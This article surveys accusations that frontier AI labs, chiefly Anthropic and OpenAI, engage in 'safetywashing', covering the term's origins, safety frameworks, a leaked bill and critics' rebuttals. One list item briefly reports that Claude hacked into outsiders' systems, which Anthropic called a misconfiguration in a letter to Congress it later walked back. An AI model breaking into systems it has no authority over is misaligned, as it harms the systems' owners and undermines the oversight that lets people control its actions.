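# Safetywashing accusations against frontier AI labs

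## What "safetywashing" means and where the charge came from

Safetywashing means presenting a company, product or project as safer, or more committed to safety, than it is. Critics make this charge against frontier labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies employ safety researchers and publish safety policies while competing to build systems that many of their own staff consider dangerous. Critics argue that the talk of safety shields this competition from scrutiny. The labs respond that their safety work is real and that they fund it.

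The term "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing". *Safetywashing* (Adam Scholl, 2022), a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Scholl wrote that Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl took this account from a book clearly hostile to Chevron and acknowledged that it might be misleading, but confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist.

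Scholl's next example, hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels, is less damning. Scholl guessed that the signs do the environment a little good on balance, and some hoteliers are surely sincere. But Scholl suspected that hotels would care less about wasted water if utilities cost less, and that Chevron would care less about El Segundo Blue butterflies if environmental regulation cost it less. On this account, the most central cases of greenwashing involve deception, but a useful and sincere gesture can count as a less central case if the company would do less of it once it stopped being profitable.

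Scholl expected the same thing to happen in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The field was attracting money, attention and recruits, so more people would gain by passing off their projects as alignment work. Scholl's one example was a start-up, not a frontier lab, that planned to train AI models to operate every API in the world (an API lets one program control another) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl acknowledged not having spoken to anyone there. In the comments, Scholl made a point closer to the present dispute, arguing that when an organisation's leaders pay lip service to safety but spend only a small fraction of its resources on it, people wrongly conclude that building more capable AI will help safety.

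### The older charge of ethics washing

Scholl searched for the word "safetywashing" before posting and found little, but a commenter called jacquesthibs remembered hearing it often while working in AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. That recollection is hard to check. The related charge of "ethics washing" appeared in print that year. It accuses companies of adopting ethical principles or ethics boards for show, often to avoid regulation.

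Ben Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited the phrase to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner argued that policymakers agreed something must be done about technology but could not agree what, so ethics became a soft option that gave existing self-regulation a nobler name and left the law unchanged. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, for which the panellist blamed the British government.

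Wagner did not think all ethics work was like this, and proposed six minimum conditions for taking it seriously. A company should involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent oversight, and explain how it reaches decisions. It should keep a stable list of standards and justify why it chose those values over others. It should never treat ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights, and it should state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Several of these conditions could be used almost unchanged to test an AI lab's safety policy.

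The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the accusation as a member of the 52-person expert group that spent nine months writing the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, which the Commission presented in April 2019. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", though also the best text in the world on the subject. He argued that their guiding idea of "trustworthy AI" was conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger with draft passages that were left out of the final version, shared the disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Later that month, in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019),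 Metzinger accused technology firms of building an "industry" of ethics washing and funding academic research to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation.

Wagner and Metzinger worried that legislators might not regulate companies that looked ethical enough, while Scholl worried that people in the alignment field might give their labour and goodwill to projects that did not deserve them. Accusations against the frontier labs now draw on both worries, since a reputation for safety may help a lab recruit worried researchers and persuade governments that it can police itself.

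### How safetywashing works, and whom it harms

A post of 13 January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, set out the idea more fully. Its author had drafted it before noticing Scholl's. It defined safetywashing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not so. Because the definition includes claims about priorities, a company can safetywash even if nothing it has released has yet hurt anyone.

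The post listed several ways to do it. A company might pick whichever safety paradigm suits it and concentrate on that. It might say "safety" when it means other qualities the public wants, such as freedom from bias or hateful output. It might start a safety team, feature the team in the press and in conversations with worried outsiders, and give it little power. Or it might encourage the view that people who worry about AI are crazy. The author granted that some of this could be better than doing nothing, and still thought that it made the overall risk worse, through four kinds of harm:

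- **Confusion.** Words such as "safety" lose their meaning, and people working on the problem lose track of what matters.
- **Accidental harm.** People who believe the claims take jobs at harmful companies, or give them money, and so do damage they never intended.
- **False security.** Everyone else relaxes, and puts less work into preparing for the danger or limiting it.
- **Thwarted incentive.** A company that already enjoys the approval a safe product would earn has less reason to make the product safe.

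The last of these best explains why a half-sincere safety programme could be worse than none. This explanation holds only if outsiders would otherwise press the company to do better and the programme relieves that pressure. Without that pressure, even a token safety team may be a small gain.

Accidental harm can affect people who work in AI safety. In a comment on Scholl's post, MathiasKB described leaving a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament with only a strained idea of how the work would make AI safer. MathiasKB found that most people in the field seemed to be making similar mistakes. A reader of the 2023 post blamed the labs, writing that people worried about extinction from AI had been far too placated by the safety teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI and should push for a moratorium instead.

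### Deception, bent judgement and misleading tests

People use the word "safetywashing" in different senses. In the harshest sense, it means deliberate deception, where executives seek publicity by making safety claims they know are false or inflated. Safetywashing in this sense cannot be accidental.

Others apply the word to sincere work distorted by a company's incentives. Researchers at a lab may honestly believe that their project reduces risk, yet their mistakes may consistently favour their employer, or commercial advantage may explain their choice of project better than concern about danger does. They compare the labs to tobacco companies, whose statisticians probably found some way to regard their work as honest, though outsiders were still right to distrust the results. They argue that, with billions of dollars at stake in AI, suspicion is the sensible starting point and not an insult.

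Defenders of the labs' researchers find the comparison with tobacco scientists unfair. Tobacco scientists did not generally come from the anti-smoking movement, whereas many safety researchers were worried about AI long before a lab hired them. If these researchers do useless or harmful work, defenders argue, the simpler explanation is that they are mistaken. Defenders also argue that if the safetywashing were deliberate, some true believers should quit and say so. Critics reply that much worse conduct has gone unreported in other organisations, and that most harm comes from people who have convinced themselves they are doing right.

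The defenders' argument works better against a charge of lying than against a charge of bias. Researchers who have worried about AI for years are less likely to be cynically faking concern, but their history offers much less protection against the combined influence of a salary, company shares and admired colleagues. To show deception, a critic needs some sign that people inside the company knew better, such as private statements that contradict public ones. Bias shows up, if at all, as a pattern over time, in which a company's revisions and close decisions tend to go in its own favour.

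A third meaning concerns tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave a few dozen language models a general capability score and checked how closely it correlated with their results on supposed safety benchmarks. For MT-Bench, a conversation test used to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%, close to the 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its safety score rise, and advertise ordinary progress as safety progress. The dispute over the frontier labs is about deception and distorted judgement, and a lab could use a poor benchmark without being guilty of either.

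### Who decides what counts as safe?

The main objection to the word "safetywashing" appeared in the comments on the 2023 forum post. One reader argued that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions or inspect how it treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The reader's example was the tactic of saying "safety" to mean freedom from bias. Making an AI system harmless now might be highly relevant to making a later one harmless, the reader argued, so the post had treated one side of an open argument as settled. The reader predicted that the word would become "a bludgeon" against anyone whose idea of safety differed from the speaker's.

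The post's author accepted much of this and did not want to give people more rhetorical weapons. The author questioned whether the right approach to climate or humane farming is so clear, and then described three developers who might all work on reducing sexist output. The first does it as practice for controlling far more powerful systems. The second thinks sexism is worth fighting in its own right. The third finds catastrophic risk too hard, notices that the public also worries about sexism, and works on that instead while calling it safety. The author thought only the third was likely to cause the confusion the post had warned about.

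The objector then offered a case that fitted none of these, and admitted to sharing the views of the researcher it described. This researcher believes misused or misaligned AI could kill significant numbers of people, through faulty weapons or medical diagnosis, but finds the arguments for human extinction flimsy and works on nearer dangers. The objector's point was that this person is literally making AI safer and could still be accused of safetywashing. The objector and the author nearly agreed on a remedy, which was that people who mean preventing extinction could say "existential safety" and leave "safety" to everyone else.

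Clearer vocabulary protects researchers with unfashionable priorities, who mislead nobody by stating them. But it doesn't help outsiders judge whether a lab that says "existential safety" is doing enough of it, because experts disagree about what would be enough. The charge of safetywashing is easier to support when a company fails to meet a standard it has announced. If a lab says it will test a model before release and then doesn't, critics can point to the broken commitment without resolving the debates about AI safety.

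### The promises the labs have made

Such standards exist because the labs have made voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law obliges a company to make or keep. The first large set came on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The fact sheet set no numerical targets or penalties. Some promises, such as testing before release, were easy to check, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken others, such as "prioritizing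 research" on the risks to society.

The pledges made at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 were more specific. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's own rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and responding to any it finds. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the thresholds, the companies promised not to develop or deploy it. But each company could set its own thresholds, with outside advice, and its approach could "evolve" as long as it explained the changes publicly.

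Some labs had already written frameworks by then. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, now lists nine versions in its index *Published company policies*, including version 3.0 from February 2026. By December 2025, twelve companies had frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks provided for their own revision. Nine included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight included conditions for halting its development.

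The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading labs were issuing fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. It is disputed how far the companies have kept their voluntary promises.

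## The charge that safety branding covers a race, and the labs' reply

Even if the labs kept every promise, AI-safety advocates, who chiefly fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, would still have a complaint. They argue that a reputation for safety can itself make the world more dangerous, in four steps:

1. A lab warns that the technology it is building could be catastrophic.
2. Its warnings and safety research earn it a reputation for responsibility, which attracts staff, money and political trust.
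3. The staff, money and trust help the lab build the technology sooner.
4. The reputation therefore adds to the danger the lab warned about.

This argument doesn't require anyone to lie, because a lab could believe all its own warnings, do good safety research, and still bring the danger closer.

The labs' warnings about AI and their reputations for safety are matters of fact, and are easiest to check for Anthropic, which has built its name on safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to wield it. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026 and warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

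The reputation has clearly attracted staff. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI-safety community, according to Nolan, and people from that community have continued to join. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described leaving a job studying the stakes of advanced AI at a large philanthropic funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Political trust is also part of the company's stated plan. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Anthropic has long argued that leading in AI gives it influence in Washington, where it can press for adequate rules. The reputation's effect on investment is harder to isolate. Some early investors were worried about AI, but a company with such a popular product would attract capital whatever its reputation.

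Whether a safety-focused lab speeds up AI depends on what would have happened without it. Defenders argue that well-known founders could have raised the same money from ordinary venture capitalists, and that computing power would have kept getting cheaper. They also say that if everyone who worried about AI refused to work at the frontier, people who care less about the risks would build the same systems. Critics reply that some of Anthropic's founders had contributed to the race themselves by scaling up OpenAI's GPT models before leaving, and that one more strong competitor makes every lab hurry.

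The last step needs a further assumption, because a lab could speed up AI and still make it safer overall. Anthropic says it competes at the frontier to raise the whole industry's safety standards, a strategy it calls the "race to the top." CA23 (2026) granted in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a mostly critical post, that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described a race in the opposite direction in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, arguing that when labs loosen their commitments, AI development speeds up, which gives them a reason to loosen their commitments further. Both effects could be real, and nobody can compare them directly because we can't observe how the past five years would have gone without Anthropic.

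### OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team

An early dispute of this kind concerned OpenAI. In July 2023 the company announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be spent over four years. Because the promise didn't cover computing power secured later, the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips.

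In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike had resigned that month, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to do similar work.

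OpenAI's 2023 announcement had also invited researchers to apply, so the pledge helped the company recruit whether or not it delivered the chips. Leike's next move also fits the advocates' argument. After losing faith in OpenAI's commitment to safety, he stayed in the industry and joined a competitor with a better reputation.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

By late 2026 Anthropic was the main target. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The signatories say Anthropic warns that this "could concentrate power and escape human control, yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules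 that suited it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good.

CAIS organised the statement, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, although Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the nonprofit only as joining a "rare coalition". Constantin listed three specific charges from CAIS:

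- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety framework, the RSP, a change it defends as necessary flexibility.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about investors, that the company is raising money on the very thing it calls dangerous, is the closest to the advocates' four-step argument. American companies that sell shares must disclose serious risks, so the warning in the prospectus, even printed beside a sales pitch, is weak evidence of either candour or hypocrisy. The pitch matters more, because investors who pay for faster self-improvement will expect to get it.

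The list of signatories is strange. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, appear with open-source advocates such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. Three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics signed, as did a former prime minister of Nepal and Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who accused technology firms of ethics washing in 2019. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS and co-wrote the 2024 benchmark paper *Safetywashing*, told reporters that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

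The list of signatories is broad enough that the complaint is hard to dismiss as one faction's grudge. It is much weaker evidence for the four-step argument, because some signatories want AI built quickly and can't be objecting to speed. They can object to one company gathering power, which is a complaint the text makes. A few signatories also have competing businesses, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival lab xAI and now runs another AI company.

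Ten days later, Nolan quoted an Anthropic spokesperson on the wider dispute. The spokesperson said the company had sought to show that it could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that labs would compete on safety, and that it remained true to that vision. This restates the "race to the top" argument without addressing the three charges.

### Former insiders, and what a worried lab owes everyone else

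Some critics have worked inside the labs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X in September 2026. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

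Partial agreement from within Anthropic's safety effort may be more telling. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Hubinger, an alignment research lead at the company, answered that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment. Hubinger considered today's models low risk but worried about later ones that could repeatedly improve themselves. This is poor evidence of deception, since Hubinger said it publicly while working there, but it supports the charge of racing because the company is pressing on towards systems that one of its own alignment leads doubts it will be able to control.

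Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, was harsher. He told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler was reporting other people's opinions, and his own inside experience was at a competitor. The description could also fit a careful company, because if the first lab to build uncontrollable AI is the one that kills everyone, the leading lab is the most likely to do so even if it takes more care than the others.

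Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, made an argument that doesn't depend on what would have happened without Anthropic. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026), as he signs himself, noted that the leaders of AI companies admit a sizable chance of disaster and excuse themselves by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares was unsure whether that is moral, but he was confident that anyone who takes on building superintelligence also takes on "an even greater responsibility" to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

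This argument is strong because it holds even if the labs' main premise is true and the race would go on without Anthropic. A company that believed this, and believed its own warnings, should be using its money, fame and access to get the race slowed for everybody. Soares complained that Amodei does much less. When the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to whether Coxon's criticism had been aimed mainly at Anthropic. In Soares's account, Amodei came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

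Amodei has made some of the effort Soares asks for, including a 2026 essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The next question was what Anthropic would ask lawmakers to do.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been sharing with a few congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also override parts of state law. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before Congress, and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

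Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the thresholds came from existing California law. He said Commerce Department officials, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, would ask a federal court to block a model because such a large power needed a guard against abuse. He added that the draft left out some ideas, including those in the essay on pacing, because they were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz objected that a frontier model can do irreversible damage, so the government should be able to block it first and argue afterwards.

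Anthropic promised revisions, including a clearer role for the states. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". They had reason to be, because the case for tolerating a safety-minded lab at the frontier rests partly on how it will use its influence in Washington, and parts of the draft would have made the government's job harder. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, which doesn't fit a simple story of a company writing its own rules.

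### Nathan Calvin's nine complaints and Dario Amodei's nine answers

Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate who investigates the labs, responded to the affair by asking what Anthropic even is and listing nine things that made it hard to tell. Amodei replied at length, and Mowshowitz published the reply with a summary of both lists.

Four of Calvin's complaints were about speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips and signed deals for $500 billion of computing power. It was using huge amounts of computing power to accelerate AI research, and Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei called this ordinary business for a frontier company and pointed out that it came before the call to pace the frontier.

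Calvin also complained about Anthropic's February rewrite of its RSP and the weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside it. The framework has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

The other three were about how Anthropic had dealt with the public and the government:

- It wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked into outsiders' systems, blaming a "misconfiguration" and denying that they were evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back.
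- It commented, after a set of accords at the White House, that "you can't do safety from second place".
- It circulated the draft bill.

Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled these three better and took responsibility, though Mowshowitz read him as also thinking that the right number of mistakes for a company is not zero.

Amodei then offered nine things that Anthropic had done for safety over the same year at a cost to its business. It had:

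- backed California's Senate Bill 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed;
- put strict safeguards on biological information, after worrying results in trials of how far its models could help people misuse biology;
- delayed the release of its Mythos model;
- published an essay on policy, *Policy on the AI Exponential*;
- clashed with the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself;
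- supported controls on chip exports;
- refused to sell to companies based in China;
- published extensive reports on its models and their risks;
- given 5% in stock to a public benefit fund.

Amodei believed that this list far outweighed Calvin's. He also thought that many of the complaints were really about the race to the top, which he believed works far better when the company practising it is at the frontier.

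### What the costly signals prove

Amodei's defence relies on costly signals, actions that show sincerity because an insincere company would be unwilling to make the sacrifices they require. He admitted that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for every action he cited. Mowshowitz accepted that the sacrifices were substantial and saw no nefarious schemes, but thought other legitimate considerations had compelled Anthropic to act in several cases.

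The clash with the Pentagon is the hardest to explain as self-interest. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Few companies would pick that fight for publicity, though it may have won Anthropic some admirers. The gift of stock was also expensive, worth roughly $88 billion at the end of the first day's trading if the 5% refers to the whole company. Anthropic also gives up revenue by turning away Chinese customers.

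The other evidence of sincerity is more mixed. Export controls limit what Anthropic's Chinese competitors can build. Complying with Senate Bill 53 is easier for a company that has had a safety framework since 2023. The biological safeguards probably annoy some legitimate scientists, but they also protect Anthropic from being the company whose product helped someone make a weapon. Essays and reports require little sacrifice by comparison, though a frank report can embarrass the company that publishes it. None of these benefits shows that Anthropic acted in bad faith, but a less sincere company might have done the same, so these acts are weaker evidence of sincerity than the dispute with the Pentagon.

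Amodei's list is decent evidence against the harshest accusation, that Anthropic's concern for safety is a pose. It is a much weaker answer to the charge of racing, because that charge never depended on insincerity. Giving away stock and refusing military uses don't slow the development of more capable AI. Delaying Mythos put off sales, but a lab can still use an unreleased model for its own research, which is why Calvin's complaint about internal use matters. Export controls slow other developers but not Anthropic. The list is mostly about what Anthropic gave up, while Calvin's first four items are about how fast it is going, so the two can't simply be weighed against each other.

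Amodei would say that Anthropic has to move fast because only a lab at the frontier can raise the other labs' standards. That position is coherent, but it requires Anthropic to explain what it will do with its lead. CA23 inferred from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. It estimated that the lead would probably be less than a month. If that is right, the race leaves very little time for the research that is supposed to justify it, and Anthropic would need its competitors or a government to slow down too.

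Mowshowitz took neither side. He credited Anthropic with bold stands, an unusual governance structure and a relatively strong safety culture that he still considered inadequate, and called it a frustrating company that could be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thought the verdict depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If careful work along Anthropic's present lines can do it, the company looks good and its lapses look fixable. If the problem is well beyond those methods, he thought, things look grim for everyone, however much Anthropic has given up.

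## The charge that talk of future danger is marketing

In the dispute over racing, Anthropic and its critics agree that advanced AI may be catastrophic. AI-ethics critics, who focus mainly on the harms AI causes now, reject that premise. They say the labs define "safety" as preventing a hypothetical disaster, and so take credit for safety while their products keep hurting people.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, made this case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The present harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They complained that AI companies had instead warned of extinction and made "toothless" promises at the White House in 2023, and that corporate research misdirected regulators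 towards imaginary scenarios. Bender had been blunter in a tweet quoted in Goudarzi (2023), saying that "AI bros" scream about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices.

Bender and three co-authors, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, had also objected when an open letter calling for a pause in AI development cited their research. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they said harm comes from the acts of people and corporations. On this view, talk of a machine that might decide to kill everyone draws attention away from the company that built it.

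In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) pointed out that major companies said they were investing heavily in AI safety research even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Lazar and Nelson wanted to limit both current and potential dangers through a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the people and institutions around a system as well as its software.

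### Heidy Khlaaf on what "safety" used to mean

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the policy research nonprofit AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and once worked on safety at OpenAI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) accused AI labs of "safety revisionism", borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering while discarding the standards behind it.

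In traditional safety engineering, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers must then show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays below that threshold. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. The strictest grade on one scale for safety equipment allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the equipment is needed.

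Khlaaf and West found nothing comparable in the labs' safety frameworks. A "safety case" traditionally means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use. Google DeepMind's framework instead used safety cases to help set the target that a safety case is supposed to show a system has met. Other proposals included promises that models would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the phrase or attaching a number to it. Khlaaf and West argued that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general, and that testing a general-purpose model in the abstract likewise can't show that it is safe for choosing military targets.

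The paper is mainly about military AI, where this argument is strongest because the use is specific and mistakes kill people. The argument is harder to apply to an AI system that escapes human control, because engineers have no long record of such failures to calculate a rate from. Khlaaf and West treat these scenarios as too speculative to verify. A safety advocate would reply that missing data doesn't make the risk small. That reply doesn't answer their point about who chooses the threshold, which applies to any risk, however speculative.

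Khlaaf has applied the criticism to Anthropic. After the company dropped its pause commitments in February 2026, she said it was shedding the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. In her view, Anthropic's policies had always focused too much on distant catastrophe and too little on harm from existing technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She also called the company's safeguard against helping people build nuclear weapons "security theater", according to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*. She argued that a filter has nothing to hold back if Claude never learned any nuclear secrets. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did, because they can't inspect Claude's training data.

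### Does catastrophe crowd out everything else?

The ethics critics' case is strongest if attention to future catastrophe leads to neglect of the people AI harms now. Kayser-Bril (2026) argued in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that it did. In this account, tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives changed the subject to future threats. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the industry leaders' warning about extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules the companies had designed. Kayser-Bril wrote that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The sequence is suggestive, but many companies and governments had ordinary commercial reasons to want a weaker law.

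*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on how headlines about existential risk affect public opinion. The 10,800 participants, in the United States and Britain, saw either those headlines, headlines about immediate harms or benefits, or no headlines. The existential risk headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. One experiment found a drop of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in how serious people thought those harms would be, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and a larger follow-up found no drop.

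This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can worry about only one thing, but it offers little evidence about officials, whose time and budgets are limited. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) notes that the funder Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. This doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to fighting discrimination.

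The labs' requests to lawmakers are more revealing. Sarah Myers West, Khlaaf's co-author, observed in AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI* that OpenAI always qualified its calls for regulation, for example by limiting the rules to artificial general intelligence or to models above some threshold. Such rules would exempt everything the company was already selling.

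### When a warning is also an advertisement

The critics' second argument is that calling a product dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that companies seeking enormous investment need to sell an enormously powerful technology, and that few things sound more powerful than the ability to end civilisation. Serazio thought warnings from Dario Amodei and from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, were part of the pitch, "intentional or not". Richard Seymour argued more harshly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who predict extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

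Serazio's argument is about the effect of a warning, so proof that the speaker was sincere wouldn't refute it. Evidence that fear attracts money would support it, but Serazio's own study of more than seventy AI commercials points partly the other way, because it found themes of empowerment and efficiency. AI companies seem to prefer selling convenience when they advertise to ordinary customers, though investors may respond differently to talk of danger.

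One way to help tell a sincere warning from an advertisement is to check whether the speaker gave the same warning before there was much to sell. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead who in September put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, passes this test. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) notes that Hubinger had given similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk, before Claude existed. Sam Altman's record is more ambiguous. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech conspiracy?* thought it consistent with someone who hyped extinction risk to win support for OpenAI and played it down once that became more profitable.

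A sincere warning should also contain enough detail for outsiders to prove it wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) criticised the report OpenAI published with GPT-4 for telling an alarming story about the model's behaviour without mentioning the human prompts and interventions behind it. Khlaaf called Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model it held back from general release, "a marketing post". In press excerpts collected by the AI Now Institute, she objected that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates or comparison with existing security tools, and that the limited release kept independent experts from checking its claims.

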